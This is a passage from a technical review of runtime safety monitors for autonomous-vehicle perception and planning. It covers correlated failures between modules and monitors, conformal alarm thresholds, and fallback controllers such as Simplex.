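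The separate monitor gave better probabilities than the ensemble. Rabiee and Biswas measured this by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predicted distribution fits the actual errors more closely. The monitor scored −0.87 in the city and −0.81 in the neighbourhood, compared with −0.82 and −0.77 for the ensemble. This matters if a planner compares the risk of several routes, because an alarm alone is not enough for that.

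The monitor also used much less time and memory, taking 16.7 milliseconds per image and 17 MB, while the ensemble took 244.9 milliseconds and 222 MB. This makes the monitor nearly 15 times faster, but that overstates its advantage if the ensemble's time covers all three runs of GA-Net, because the robot needs one of those runs anyway. In that case, one run would take about 82 milliseconds and GA-Net plus its monitor about 98, so the ensemble would take about two and a half times as long. A larger ensemble might detect more. Weiss and Tonella found that accuracy levels off at about 20 members, which would take 1.6 seconds per image with GA-Net.

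Separate monitors did better in other tests. Daftry and colleagues' monitor beat depth variance, and Kuhn's segmentation monitor narrowly beat an ensemble overall, though averaging the two worked better still.

### Steering networks in simulation

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* compares ensembles with two separate monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye, on networks that steer a simulated car. SelfOracle is based on an autoencoder, and ThirdEye computes a heatmap of the image regions that influence the steering. Ensembles predicted failures better than both monitors under all the conditions tested, and the differences were statistically significant.

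The ensembles of steering networks also ran quickly, unlike the ensemble of GA-Nets. Each network takes up about 4.7 MB, so an ensemble of five processed an image in 2.5 milliseconds and one of fifty took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles because of its heatmaps. A separate monitor therefore saves computing time only when the module it watches is large.

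SelfOracle learned from normal driving alone, so this result does not show that an ensemble would beat a monitor trained on failures. In Kuhn's tests on BMW data, an image monitor trained on disengagements clearly beat the variance among five steering networks, although that was a weak test of built-in uncertainty. Together, the two results suggest that training a monitor on labelled failures matters more than keeping it separate from the driving model.

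### Reading a model's internal values

Many learned monitors use the internal values of the model they watch. This seems sensible because the model computes its output from those values and may discard warning signs in the process. In September 2026, Advani and colleagues tested whether the internal values help a monitor that already has the output. They used LaneSegNet, which turns images from seven cameras into a lane map, and VAD, an end-to-end planner.

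For LaneSegNet, Advani and colleagues counted a frame as a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the real lanes they matched. One monitor used a summary of the model's internal values, and another used only 167 numbers computed from the predicted map, such as the lanes' confidence, length and curvature. For VAD, a plan counted as a failure in the main test if it was on average more than 2 metres from the path a human driver took over the next three seconds. One monitor used 512 internal values, and the other used 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and six points on the planned path. For both models, they also trained a monitor on both sets of inputs together.

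| Failure to predict | AUROC, internal values | AUROC, output and car's state | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane map: lanes off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 (output only) | 0.811 |
| Plan: more than 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Plan: more than 1 m to one side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Plan: final direction off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
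| Plan: within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
| Plan: touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Internal values predicted failures well on their own, but adding them to the output brought no measurable gain. For lanes, AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008), so the data are compatible with a small loss or a very small gain. Advani and colleagues also combined the final risk scores of the two lane monitors. When they rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, the share of failures among the rest fell only from 32.9% to 32.8%.

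Advani and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the main test on VAD. The label measures the distance between the planned path and the human's, and the monitor already receives the planned path. If a car is travelling at 14 m/s and the plan has it nearly stop within three seconds, the monitor can predict a large distance without any information about the road, because the human probably drove on. The plan may still be safe.

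They therefore added the last two tests in the table. One label depends on the true positions of other road users and the other on the edge of the road, neither of which is included in the 24 numbers. Internal values still brought no clear advantage. This answers much of the objection, although they report no monitor that combined both sources for the road-user test. Both monitors were also much weaker on that test, which is the one closest to a collision.

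The high scores for the plan's final direction are also misleading because a monitor can apparently exceed an AUROC of 0.9 mainly by detecting that the car is turning. Large errors in direction are rare on straight roads and common on bends, so the driving command alone reaches 0.795. On sharp bends, where most of these failures happen, every monitor was close to chance.

Whether internal values appear to be the best signal also depends on what they are compared with. In a further test, which counted a collision or a large departure from the human's path as a failure, internal values scored 0.844. This was higher than the car's state and command (0.753) or the planned path and command (0.815), but lower than the state, path and command together (0.900).

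These results are consistent with the information argument. VAD computes its path from the internal values and the command, so together they contain what is needed to reconstruct the path. But a small network with limited training data may learn more from 24 meaningful numbers than from 512 that are hard to interpret. The lane monitor also received a heavily compressed version of LaneSegNet's internal values, so the test does not show what a larger monitor could extract from all of them. Advani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they tested only two models on recorded data.

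The lane test may favour monitors that read only a model's outputs, because it measures only lanes that LaneSegNet found. A lane missing from the map doesn't count as a failure, yet missing objects are the hardest errors to notice in an output. For errors in what a model did report, though, the audit shows that engineers who buy a sealed module from a supplier can build a competitive monitor without access to its internals.

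### Which signals can reveal which failures

Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds of input that make perception fail. Some look ordinary. Others contain an object of a class the model doesn't know, such as a dog, or a known object in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer images. Fog, darkness or a faulty sensor can degrade the image, and an attacker can alter the scene to cause confident errors. The table combines these with failures from elsewhere in the pipeline. Its entries are judgements based on how each signal works, since no single experiment covers them all.

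| Failure | Model's own score | Ensemble disagreement | Novelty detector | Monitor trained on failure labels | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class in an ordinary image | Often | Often | Rarely | If the labels contain similar errors | Rarely, unless a second sensor recognises classes |
| Missed object | No, because it has no score | If one member detects it | Only if the scene is unusual | If the labels contain similar misses | If another sensor detects it |
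| Object of unknown class | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Only if it resembles a labelled failure | Yes, if lidar or radar detects an obstacle |
| Known object in unfamiliar form | Sometimes | Unless all members make the same error | Sometimes | If the labels contain similar cases | Yes, if lidar or radar detects an obstacle |
| Fog, darkness or sensor noise | Often | Often | Often | If the labels cover such conditions | If the other sensor still works |
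| Deliberate manipulation | Rarely | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | If the attack affects only one sensor |
| Wrong match in stereo or mapping | No, if the formula assumes correct matches | Only if the members match differently | Rarely | If the labels contain similar surfaces | Yes, by comparison with lidar |
| Sound plan from a false object list | No | No, if all planners use the same list | Sometimes | If the labels use true positions | If the check has its own perception |
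| Car does not follow the plan | No | No | No | Only if it receives the car's motion | Yes, with a residual test |

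## When the module and its monitor fail together

A monitor that catches many failures in tests may still miss the most important ones on the road, because whatever makes the module fail can also make the monitor fail. How well the pair protects a vehicle therefore depends on how often both fail on the same input.

### The conditional miss probability

A failure goes undetected when the module fails and the monitor raises no alarm:

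$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = P(\text{module fails}) \times P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{module fails})$$

The second factor, the conditional miss probability, is one minus the detection rate. It is calculated only over cases in which the module fails, so a monitor with a low error rate over all inputs can still have a high miss probability. If a module fails once in 1,000 cases, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time but misses every failure.

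Suppose that a perception module fails once in 1,000 cases and that its monitor missed 10% of the failures in a test. This suggests one undetected failure in 10,000 cases. But the test drives took place under cloud, and on the road a fifth of the module's failures come from glare. The monitor uses the same camera, so glare blinds it too. It misses 90% of the failures in glare and 10% of the others:

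$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

The true figure is therefore 2.6 undetected failures in 10,000 cases. The monitor still catches nearly three quarters of all failures, but 69% of those it misses occur in glare. Halving the miss rate in glare would reduce the figure to 1.7, compared with 2.2 for halving it in all other conditions.

In this example, glare causes a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes both the module and its monitor fail. Measuring the effect of glare requires module failures recorded under those conditions, which are usually scarce. Even if the monitor caught every one of 20 recorded glare failures, its true miss rate in glare could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

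The conditional miss probability can also change when the monitor stays the same. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated the testing of a vehicle with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that could trigger emergency action. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that further training could even make the vehicle less safe overall while making the controller itself safer.

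Further training can make a controller fail less often but leave more of its failures undetected. Suppose a controller fails 100 times in 100,000 cases and the monitor misses 10 of these failures. Further training removes 50 failures, all of which the monitor would have caught, and adds 5 that it misses. The controller now fails 55 times, but 15 failures go undetected instead of 10. Developers who retrain a module therefore need to test it again together with its monitor.

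### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem long before neural networks, in N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

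Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests.

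More than one program failed in 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 126. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were far worse than this average. One program failed 323 of the million tests, and another, from a different university, failed every one of those 323. The second program was therefore a poor check on the first, even though it failed only 936 tests in total, or less than 0.1%.

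Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to specific mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those tests.

Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe earlier models in which the probability that two channels both fail is

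$$p_A \, p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the channels' overall failure probabilities, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their failure probabilities on a particular input. The covariance is positive when both channels tend to find the same inputs difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each then fails once in 1,000 cases. Even if their failures on hard inputs are unrelated, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000 cases, which is 100 times the figure of 1 in a million that multiplying the overall rates would give.

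The experiment was limited to one problem and to programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also counted any error among 241 results as a failure, so two programs that failed on the same test may have produced different outputs, which a comparison would have revealed. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. They concluded only that redundant programs may help, but by less than the assumption of independence predicts.

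Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with them again. Assuming that these versions fail independently would be risky. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. When more accurate models are wrong, they agree even more often.

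### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid estimating the covariance, but it works only for a very simple second channel. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

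Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails when it is needed, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
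3. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed property of B, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular occasion.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

If the module fails once in 1,000 times and there is a 1% chance that its monitor is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 times.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and a misunderstanding of what the system must do could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for faults common to both channels, and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value. Adding this term doubles the bound in the example.

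The bound does not help with most of the learned monitors in earlier sections. A neural network that estimates risk from images will certainly miss some failures, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is $p_A$, the same as with no monitor. The bound is better suited to a monitor that is a short formula, such as the following-distance check in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

For a monitor that watches a system continuously, Littlewood and Rushby's bound on the rate of undetected failures is

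$$M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1},$$

where $F_A$ is the failure rate of the monitored system, $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and $M_1$ is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. Suppose a planner that receives correct distances follows too closely once in 10,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the formula's implementation has a fault. The second term is then one failure in 10 million hours. But suppose that perception also overestimates the distance to the car in front once in 20,000 hours, and that the planner and the formula both use this distance. $M_1$ is then 500 times as large as the second term, and further work on verifying the formula would achieve almost nothing.

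A monitor can also meet its specification perfectly and still check the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in May 1997. A monitor on board treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

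### Error correlation between vision networks

Modern perception is too complex for a claim of perfection, so the correlation has to be measured. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive what it does to a pair of networks. If each network fails with a small probability $p$, and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, then

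$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho \, p + p^2.$$

Dividing the probability that both networks fail by $p$ gives the probability that the second fails when the first does, which is about $\rho + p$. If a monitor misses a failure of the first network whenever the second is also wrong, its probability of missing such a failure therefore nearly equals the correlation when failures are rare. If each network fails once in 1,000 cases, both fail once in a million cases when they are independent, 11 times in a million when the correlation is 0.01, and about 580 times in a million when it is 0.58.

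Gottschalk and colleagues asked whether redundancy could make it practical to prove that automated driving is safer than human driving. On their most favourable assumptions, testing a single perception system directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent systems would reduce this to 52 million, because each could fail much more often. With a correlation of only 0.01 between the two, the number rises to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as the direct test. Butler and Finelli of NASA likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where software has to be extremely reliable.

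Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation in small image classifiers. They used EMNIST (handwritten letters), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and a set of three-dimensional digits. Each of five networks received the same digit from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors.

| Networks | Error correlation | Accuracy of single networks |
|---|---|---|
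| Letters, same training images | 0.71 | 91% |
| Letters, separate training images | 0.57–0.58 | 90% |
| Photographs, same training images | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Photographs, separate training images | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |
| Digits, different views | 0.24 | 70–82% |

When the two networks were trained on separate images of the letters, the second was wrong in about 62% of the cases in which the first was wrong, compared with 10% if their errors had been independent. They shared high-confidence errors the most. The correlation between their errors was close to 1 for the letters they scored as easiest, and between 0.25 and 0.45 for the hardest. Mislabelled letters may explain part of this, since two good networks would both be marked wrong on them.

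Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train the networks to make different errors. A mild penalty for shared errors reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but mainly because the networks made many more mistakes. Their average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

Changing the architecture made almost no difference in these tests, but the two architectures differed by only one layer. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared more varied models on CIFAR-10. Errors were strongly correlated between two convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and between two simpler neural networks, but weakly correlated across the two kinds. The researchers used only 2,000 training images and did not try to make the models accurate,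 so a real detector could behave differently.

More recent work often reports Cohen's kappa, which *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) defines for errors as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Kappa is 0 for independent errors and equals the correlation $\rho$ when both models are equally accurate.

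*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.23 between different deep vision networks, with a spread of 0.07. This is much lower than Gottschalk and colleagues' results for letters, but the tasks differ, and the measurement used simple classifiers fitted to the networks' internal values. If the same correlation held for two driving networks that each fail once in 1,000 cases, they would fail together about 230 times as often as independent ones. It might not hold, because the networks in the study fail far more often than that and rare failures may have different causes.

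Running the same model again is an even weaker check. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models on following paths through an image and answering with a sequence of colours. Kappa between repeated runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

Shared errors may also be harder to expose by altering the image slightly and checking whether the answer changes. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) examined images that a model had misclassified. On one set of images, the error persisted after the alteration in 61% of cases when at least three quarters of the models from other families had given the same wrong answer, and in 27% when at most a quarter had. This is only an association, because the comparison did not control for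 the model's confidence.

### What a module and its monitor share

Correlated failures usually have identifiable causes, some of which engineers can remove. The remedies below are based on how each cause works, but none guarantees that the module and its monitor will fail independently.

| Shared | How both can fail | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Glare or dirt hides the pedestrian from both | A monitor with a different kind of sensor | Hardware, calibration and more harmless disagreements |
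| Training images | Both lack examples of the same rare situation | Separate data from other places and seasons | More data to collect, or less for each model |
| Architecture or pretrained model | Both discard the same detail | A different kind of model, trained separately | More development and computing, perhaps lower accuracy |
| Labels | The same labelling error teaches both the wrong answer | A second team of annotators, or labels from a sensor | Duplicate work, and new errors from the second source |
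| Computer | A crash or overload stops both | A separate computer and power supply | Weight, energy and money |

Monitors often share a sensor with the module they check because it is convenient. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), for example, describes a monitor that runs beside a learned component and takes the same inputs. Such a monitor can learn to raise an alarm in glare if its training data contains failures in glare, but it cannot tell that an image is bad when the image looks normal and lacks information the monitor needs.

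A second sensor doesn't help if the signals pass through the same faulty software before they reach the two channels. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, that resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack data. Airbus uses diverse software for flight control, but this algorithm had no diverse backup.

Many developers now adapt a large pretrained general model, called a foundation model, to their task. If the detector and its monitor both start from the same foundation model, they may inherit the same blind spot, even when separate teams adapt them with separate data. Li and colleagues expect errors to become more correlated as developers rely more on foundation models and popular public datasets.

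Shared labels can also hide a failure during testing. Suppose annotators regularly overlook people sitting at bus stops. The detector learns to ignore these people, and the monitor's failure labels count each miss as a success. Both then score well on a test that uses the same labels. Only a reference from another source, such as lidar or a fresh annotation, would reveal the problem.

If a module and its monitor share a computer, a crash can stop both. A monitor that reports only faults then sends nothing, just as it does when the module is working properly. Designers can avoid this confusion by having the monitor send a regular signal while it is running and starting the fallback when the signal stops. This is easy to add, but a loose cable can also interrupt the signal and stop a car that is otherwise working.

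A much simpler second channel can remove several shared sources of failure at once. Fu and colleagues describe a proposal for a safety channel with its own sensors and a simplified model of the surroundings. In this design, the two channels also monitor each other's health. The simpler channel captures less of the scene, so it is better suited to stopping the car safely than to continuing the journey.

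### Deliberate attack

All the probabilities so far assume that difficult inputs occur by chance, but an attacker chooses them. If only one input in a billion defeats both the module and the monitor, the risk in normal traffic may be negligible, but an attacker who finds that input can use it repeatedly. The conditional miss probability measured on ordinary failures therefore does not predict performance under attack.

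A monitor that relies on the model's own confidence is clearly vulnerable to attack, because attackers aim for confident errors. A monitor that reads the same image as the module is also at risk, since an alteration that fools the module may also prevent the monitor from raising an alarm, either by accident or because the attacker designed it to do both. Ferreira and colleagues think attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors, and recommend defences designed specifically for attacks. This is their judgement from reviewing the field, not a measured failure rate.

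Published results on redundancy are more encouraging. Li and colleagues cite research that found ensembles of diverse models robust against deliberate attacks. This fits the idea that one alteration is less likely to fool models that make different errors. But a vehicle's monitor may have much more in common with the module it checks than the models in those ensembles have with each other.

A separate sensor makes an attack harder because the attacker has to create a false scene that is consistent across both sensors. An alteration visible only to a camera would leave the lidar's measurements unchanged, and the disagreement could raise an alarm. However, an attacker who only wants to stop the car just needs to make the sensors disagree.

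## From alarm to action: thresholds, fallbacks and vehicles in service

Most monitors produce a risk score, and engineers have to decide how high it must be before the vehicle brakes, stops or requests help. The right threshold depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed dangers, and on what the vehicle can still do in the time left.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the probability of a failure, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of ignoring a real one and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of reacting when nothing is wrong. If the vehicle carries on, the expected cost is $p \, C_{\text{miss}}$. If it reacts, and the reaction prevents all the harm, the expected cost is $(1 - p) \, C_{\text{false}}$. Reacting is therefore cheaper when

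$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the vehicle should react whenever the probability that something is wrong exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore react even when it is 99.8% likely that nothing is wrong.

Few reactions prevent all the harm. If braking prevents only half of it, $C_{\text{miss}}$ counts for half as much in the formula and the threshold doubles to 0.2%. If slowing down a little is a tenth as harmful as an emergency stop and does as much good, it is worthwhile from about 0.01%. A vehicle can therefore have several thresholds and slow down at a risk that would not justify a stop.

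The formula needs calibrated probabilities, so about one in 1,000 of the cases rated at 0.1% must fail. A monitor can rank cases well without being calibrated, as Rabiee and Biswas's ensemble did. If a monitor gives 0.05% to cases that fail 1% of the time, the vehicle will ignore risks ten times the 0.1% threshold.

Checking calibration at such low levels takes a lot of data. Even if 1,000 cases rated at 0.1% contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

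### Seventy-seven false alarms an hour

Suppose a monitor like Kuhn's, which detected over 86% of disengagements at a false alarm rate of just under 15%, makes one decision every seven seconds. It would make about 514 decisions an hour, and at a 15% rate, about 77 would be false alarms.

With one real failure every ten hours, the monitor would raise about 900 false alarms for each failure it caught. If a miss cost 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the monitor would be barely worth having by the cost formula. Over ten hours, 771 false alarms would cost 771 units, while an 86% chance of catching the one failure would save an average of 860. With one failure every 100 hours, the false alarms would cost about nine times as much as the monitor saved. To raise only one false alarm in ten hours, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02%.

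A false alarm can also be dangerous. In March 2025, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its driving software because it "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, notes that such braking could lead to more rear-end collisions. Its investigation covered four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users (people outside a car, such as cyclists), and three caused injuries. $C_{\text{false}}$ therefore has to include the occasional crash as well as annoyance.

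### Limiting the share of missed failures

Engineers who lack calibrated probabilities can instead limit the share of failures that the monitor misses. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this by applying conformal prediction to a few dozen recorded failures. SAFE, the failure detector for robot policies, applies the same method to successful attempts, which limits false alarms rather than misses.

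Suppose a driver-warning system predicts how close the nearest car will come, and engineers have recorded 19 cases in which another car came dangerously close. They set the alarm to sound whenever the predicted distance is no larger than the largest distance the system predicted in those 19 cases. If a 20th dangerous case arises under the same conditions, its predicted distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The alarm misses the case only if that distance is the largest, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%.

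This works no matter how bad the predictions are. Luo and colleagues use a slightly more cautious algorithm, which needs at least 20 failures for a limit of 5%. They recommend about 30 to keep false alarms down.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 failures that the engineers might have recorded. With an unlucky set, the monitor is worse, and there is a 14% chance that it misses more than 10% of failures. To be 95% confident that one particular monitor misses at most 5%, the engineers would need 59 recorded failures, again with the threshold at the largest prediction. (Luo and colleagues use a looser general bound, which puts the number at about 600.)

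Conformal prediction also assumes that the new case and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. A monitor calibrated on failures in dry weather has no guarantee in snow. Even if each new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the new cases can still depend on one another, so several misses may occur together. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to a driver who will rarely be in more than one dangerous situation, but it may matter to a company with a large fleet.

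The method was tested on recorded driving and on a robot gripper. On nuScenes, with 50 to 70 dangerous cases for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the limit and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. For the gripper, a 5% limit on misses led to false alarms on 11% of successful grasps, and a 10% limit led to false alarms on 4%. When random numbers replaced the gripper's score, the limit on misses still held but the false alarm rate was between 90% and 95%, so the guarantee alone does not show that a monitor is useful.

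They also report that misses were not strongly correlated in the driving data. But they shuffled the data before each test, which broke up the runs of similar cases in which misses would occur together.

Later work has tried to use simpler labels. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch a robot and stop any run that looks unsafe. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the robot gets close to a state in which the person stopped an earlier run. Conformal prediction sets the alarm distance to limit misses, and the method is designed to work with as few as about 25 unsafe runs. In tests with a small drone, they used the alarms to trigger a backup mode that steers towards states known to be safe, and they report that this made the drone safer over 30 flights. However, the limit on misses applies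 to the original controller, and a drone that keeps switching to a backup will reach different states and may fail in different ways.

Guaranteeing a detection rate can cause many false alarms when the underlying predictions are poor. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew a car's planned path on its front-camera image and asked a vision-language model whether the path was safe. Without calibration, the model Qwen flagged only 4.6% of the paths that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds.

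Marques and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the model's internal values and set its thresholds by conformal prediction, giving more weight to recorded scenes similar to the current one. They aimed to detect 90% of the dangerous paths. In simulated scenarios not used for calibration, the monitor detected 89.6%, but it also raised an alarm on 51.8% of the safe paths. About 16% of the paths were dangerous, so only one alarm in four was correct. With another model, Cosmos, the monitor detected 88.4% of the dangerous paths and raised an alarm on 44.5% of the safe ones.

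Conditions also change after calibration. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, says that safety guarantees based on conformal prediction fail when the road differs from the training environment. He proposes a version that allows for such differences and has tested it in simulation. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware and drifting sensors among the causes of such changes, so a robot that works for months may need recalibration even if its surroundings stay the same.

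### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can respond in a way that makes the situation safer. The main responses differ in how much time and working equipment they need. The table's entries are judgements based on how each response works.

| Response | Most useful when | Can do harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Give one sensor less weight | The alarm identifies the sensor, and others cover the same area | The sensor was right and the others were wrong |
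| Slow down | The vehicle needs more time or a shorter braking distance | Faster traffic is close behind |
| Stop in the lane | The danger is directly ahead | The vehicle blocks a junction or is hit from behind |
| Pull over and park | Perception and steering still work | The alarm is about perception or steering |
| Ask a human | The vehicle can wait for an answer | A crash is seconds away, or many vehicles ask at once |
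| Switch to a simpler controller | The simpler controller doesn't depend on the faulty part | The switch comes too late |

Slowing down greatly shortens braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 12.3 metres to stop from 14 m/s but only 6.3 metres from 10 m/s. A lower speed also gives perception more time to detect an object it has missed.

A human needs time to understand the situation after an alarm. A car travelling at 14 m/s covers 70 metres in five seconds, so even a driver behind the wheel can help only if the alarm comes early. Remote staff are better suited to advising a vehicle that has already slowed or stopped. The Next Web (2026) reports that Zoox's remote staff never drive its vehicles.

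A response can also be designed to address the weakness that caused the alarm. For example, Daftry and colleagues' drone made emergency manoeuvres that moved its camera in a way that made depth easier to estimate.

### Switching while the backup can still recover

A simpler controller can take over safely only if a safe action still exists at that moment. Zheng and colleagues express this as a condition on a set $S$ of safe states:

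$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is an action } u \text{ such that } f(x, u) \in S,$$

where $f(x, u)$ is the state that follows when the vehicle takes action $u$ in state $x$. From anywhere in $S$, the vehicle can therefore stay in $S$ indefinitely. A car 5 metres from a wall at 14 m/s has not crashed yet, but it is outside $S$, because no amount of braking can stop it in time.

The Simplex architecture puts this idea into practice by letting a simple safety controller take over from a more capable one. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes the decision module that makes the switch when the system approaches an unsafe state. To ensure safety, the module must switch while the safety controller can still recover the vehicle, allowing for everything that can happen before the module's next check.

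Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s towards a stationary lorry. The safety controller can brake at 7.5 m/s², the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the decision module checks the gap every 0.1 seconds.

- Braking takes 13.1 metres.
- The car covers 2.8 metres before the brakes respond.
- It covers another 1.4 metres before the next check.

The module must therefore switch as soon as a check finds a gap of less than 17.3 metres. If it waits until the gap is 10 metres, the car hits the lorry at 9.4 m/s (34 km/h), even though the safety controller and the brakes work perfectly.

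This calculation requires a correct distance to the lorry. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the trigger is instead an estimate, such as a 95% probability that another driver will cut in, safety depends on how reliable and well calibrated the estimate is. A learned monitor may also raise its alarm only after the car has left $S$, so its lead time matters as much as its detection rate.

Simplex is already used for tasks such as stabilising aircraft, where both controllers can do the whole job. Bansal and colleagues say that nobody has yet built a safety controller that can handle every task of a self-driving car without largely replicating the existing driving software. They therefore gave their own design a much narrower aim.

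### Synergistic Redundancy

Bansal and colleagues divide the vehicle's software into two layers. The mission layer drives the car and may contain any amount of machine learning. The safety layer contains only software that engineers can analyse and verify, and in this version its only task is to prevent crashes with obstacles that the mission layer misses. It doesn't need to classify obstacles, because the car shouldn't hit any solid object.

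The safety layer uses Depth Clustering, an algorithm that groups lidar points into obstacles by geometry alone. In earlier work, the group derived a rule for when it is certain to detect an obstacle. With the simulated lidar they used, this is the case if

$$y \ge 0.037\,x - 0.034,$$

where $y$ is the obstacle's height and $x$ is its distance, both in metres. The back of a car, which they take to be 0.75 metres high, is therefore certain to be detected within 21.2 metres. With a margin of 0.1 metres, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a computing delay of 0.01 seconds, the highest speed from which the car can always stop in time is 17.7 m/s (64 km/h).

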